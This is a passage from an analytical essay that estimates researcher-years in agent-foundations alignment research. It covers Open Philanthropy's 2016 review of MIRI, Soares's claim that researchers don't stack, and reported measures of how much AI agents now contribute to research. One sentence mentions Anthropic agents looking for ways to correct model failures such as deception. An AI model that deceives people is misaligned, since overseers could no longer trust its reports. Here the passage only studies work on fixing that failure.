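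Open Philanthropy assessed the quality of MIRI's work in 2016, when it was considering a grant, by reviewing five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about systems that reason about their own computations. Four of the five results had been written up as papers, and two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each paper, as did one or two outside academics. The fifth result, logical induction, was still unpublished, so MIRI presented it in person to Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's whole agenda.

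The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over the course of 1-3 years". The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

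This verdict implies a rough weight for MIRI's researcher-years. By the year-by-year count, MIRI spent about six researcher-years on agent foundations in those 18 months. If it produced only the five results, each researcher-year was worth between a sixth and a half of an unsupervised student's year. But the five were only a selection of its results, and Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. If the five results took half of the team's time, the weight doubles to between a third and one.

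Open Philanthropy had doubts about its own verdict. It found few people who were clearly qualified to assess the research, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not its research had made progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. They weren't, but that is weak evidence for MIRI, since poor work wouldn't have impressed them either.

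A donor who gave to MIRI after reading the review called the comparison "bemusingly unfair". The donor knew mathematics PhD students at Oxford and found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented ones, a much higher standard than the review's wording suggests. The donor also thought MIRI's main achievement was stating the problems precisely, and that some of the solutions aren't technically hard once that is done. The donor doubted that supervision was a fair basis for comparison, because a student can make quick progress by filling in the details of an established field. But the donor agreed that MIRI often wrote unclearly and that a supervisor might have helped with that.

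Jacob Steinhardt, another of the advisers, replied that the reviewers cared about theory as well as difficult proofs. He quoted an outside reviewer who asked why one paper's conditions for sensible probabilities were the right ones and complained that the paper didn't account for the computation needed to calculate them. The donor accepted the point, but the donor and the reviewers still disagreed about how to interpret unclear work. The reviewers were more sceptical, while the donor was inclined to assume that MIRI had useful ideas it couldn't yet explain, partly because MIRI had once taken more than a year to convince the donor that decision theory mattered for AI safety.

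A weight also has to reflect what the research is for. Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Someone who shares that view could admire a theorem and still give a low weight to the year spent proving it. In a later forum discussion, for example, one commenter called logical induction a work of genius but thought it was no more valuable for alignment than random philosophy.

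Opinions of the same work can also change quickly. Open Philanthropy's brief explanation for its much larger grant in late 2017 relied on one anonymous expert, who thought highly of the paper on logical induction. The 2016 review had covered that result only through a presentation. Adjusting MIRI's total for quality would therefore have given a very different answer a year later for the same years of work.

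### Do alignment researchers stack?

Even if every researcher were equally good, adding more might not speed up the work proportionally. Nate Soares argues that alignment researchers don't "stack", so quadrupling a team of highly skilled people doesn't let it finish in about a quarter of the time. Each new person with the vision to lead research tends to start in a new direction, following their own intuition. In his view, adding Wentworth does little to speed up Yudkowsky or Christiano, and Kosoy's programme doesn't overlap with any of theirs.

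Soares gives two reasons. First, there are so many possible approaches, and so few people with an intuition that could lead to a solution, that any two of these people will probably have different intuitions. Second, he tried several ways of getting people who could lead research to work in the same direction, and failed. He allows for exceptions, such as Alex Appel's work with Kosoy, and guesses that collaborators and support staff can make a leading researcher about twice as fast.

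A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows what that guess implies. If a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *k* people can divide up the rest perfectly, the speed-up is

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

The speedup can't exceed 1/*s*, however many people join, so a maximum of two means that half of the work has to happen in sequence. A team of four would then be only 1.6 times as fast as one person.

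In Soares's toy model, extra researchers add even less when they work on separate programmes. Every leading researcher would succeed after 30 years on their own path, so the first solution arrives 30 years after the first researcher started, regardless of how many others join. Soares concedes that real paths have different lengths, so newcomers help a little. For example, if every path length between 20 and 40 years is equally likely, one researcher needs 30 years on average, the fastest of four needs 24, and the fastest of nine needs 22.

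One commenter replied that most research paths fail, and nobody knows which until someone has tried them. New researchers then raise the chance that at least one person is on a good path. If each path has an independent 5% chance of working, five paths give a 23% chance of success and 20 give 64%. In this model, extra people make success more likely without making it come much sooner. The commenter suspected that Soares would mostly agree, and Soares does hope that at least one of the researchers is onto something.

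The same commenter thought far more people could lead research than Soares supposes. Many newcomers have research intuitions but believe they must fit into someone else's programme to get paid. If so, part of the problem is how the field funds people.

Others think progress requires many more people. One commenter argued that deep technical problems are usually solved by once-in-a-generation geniuses, large groups or both, and that a comparable effort on alignment would need a dozen more people of Scott Garrabrant's calibre at each of a dozen universities. Over ten years, those 144 people would spend 1,440 researcher-years, 7.5 times the middle count, and nearly all of those years would deserve a high weight.

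### Total years and years in a row

If adding researchers doesn't speed up a line of thought, how long someone has followed it matters as well as the total number of researcher-years. The lottery model used earlier gives every researcher-year the same independent chance of success, so a hundred people working for one year are as likely to succeed as one person working for a hundred years. In Soares's toy model, the hundred people would only start a hundred paths in their first year.

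The next table compares the two measures for several lines of work, using the start dates and totals estimated above.

| Line of work | Researcher-years to the end of 2026 | Longest run by one person |
|---|---|---|
| Universal AI | 45 | 27 years (Hutter, part-time) |
| MIRI's last team and its successors | 35 | 11 years (Garrabrant) |
| CORAL | 20 | 10 years (Kosoy) |
| Wentworth and Lorell | 11 | 7 years (Wentworth) |
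| Dovetail | 11 | 5 years (Altair) |

The runs are short for a field that is over 20 years old, partly because MIRI's research team changed almost completely in 2014 and again in 2017. Garrabrant's run includes two years in which the former team had to look for funding and new jobs. If a solution takes 30 years on one path, none of these people has had enough time, and the lack of a finished theory would be even weaker evidence of difficulty than it would seem from the totals.

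The figure of 30 years was only an illustration, but a commenter on Soares's argument independently suggested that new and intellectually demanding fields take 30 to 40 years to mature. In the commenter's view, the founders' ideas attract young researchers who at first only add details, and serious criticism comes only from a later generation. The commenter knew of no field that had shortened this process. If that is right, hiring more people now may do less for agent foundations than keeping the current researchers working on it.

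### Work done by AI

Researcher-years measure only people's work, so they leave out research done by AI. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November report on its use of coding agents, shows how large this omission has become at an AI company. In October, the agents completed without human help 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain all of the increase.

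There is no agreed way to convert this work into researcher-years. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) collects several measures from OpenAI, Anthropic and the independent evaluator METR. The last column of the table shows what each measure would imply if we took it at face value.

| Measure | Company | Implied work per human year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of AI research and development work | Anthropic | 1/0.74 ≈ 1.4 years |
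| The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of frontier agents | OpenAI | 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 years |
| Benchmark scores improve at 1.9 times the historical rate | Anthropic | Up to 1.9 years |
| Agents run for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day | OpenAI | 1 + 5.7 = 6.7 years |

The last figure is much too high as a measure of research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI adds up the running time of all agents, including those that other agents launch. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach counts as a full workday. The other three measures suggest that AI at most roughly doubles a researcher's output, but they come from companies whose work consists largely of code and experiments.

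AI can already do some empirical alignment research well. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to correct failures such as deception, and the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But the agents could score each method by how much of the gap to a perfect safety score it closed, and agent foundations has no such score for a new definition of agency.

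Evidence from agent foundations itself is scarce and mostly less encouraging. In the 2026 forum thread *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a researcher who works with David Lorell wrote that they try to hand something to a language model at least once a day. The models were most useful as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to a problem, and could sometimes combine these into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. They were almost always useless for anything novel. Coding had recently become much faster, but little else had changed. When someone asked about the newest models, the answer was that they were better at what earlier ones could do and that it was too soon to judge the rest.

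That was before OpenAI published an internal model's mathematical results in October 2026. Models can now prove theorems that few people could, which should help any field that needs proofs. But several researchers think the bottleneck in alignment theory is the earlier step of turning a vague idea into a precise mathematical problem. One of them knew of hardly any well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with AI risk. A more optimistic researcher answered that making proofs easier also helps people find the right definitions, because they can quickly work out what each candidate implies.

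Some theorists already use AI in their work. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a study of how a person's present and future selves can work against each other, credits AI with substantial help in developing its mathematics. Its author was in a training programme, so they may otherwise have needed a mathematical collaborator. Counting only the months the author spent would understate the work behind the paper.

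AI also creates work, because people have to check what it produces. The day after OpenAI released its mathematical results, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. In agent foundations, where a proof can be correct even if its definitions don't capture the intended concept, checking may take much of the time AI saves.

So far, AI's effect on researchers' output changes the total for agent foundations little, because it matters only for the most recent work. If AI had doubled the output of all 28 FTEs in the middle count throughout 2026, the total would rise from 192 to 220, well within the estimate's range. The comparison with interpretability would change more, because at least 300 people work on that subject. The same doubling there would add at least 300 researcher-years in 2026 alone, more than agent foundations has accumulated since 2000.
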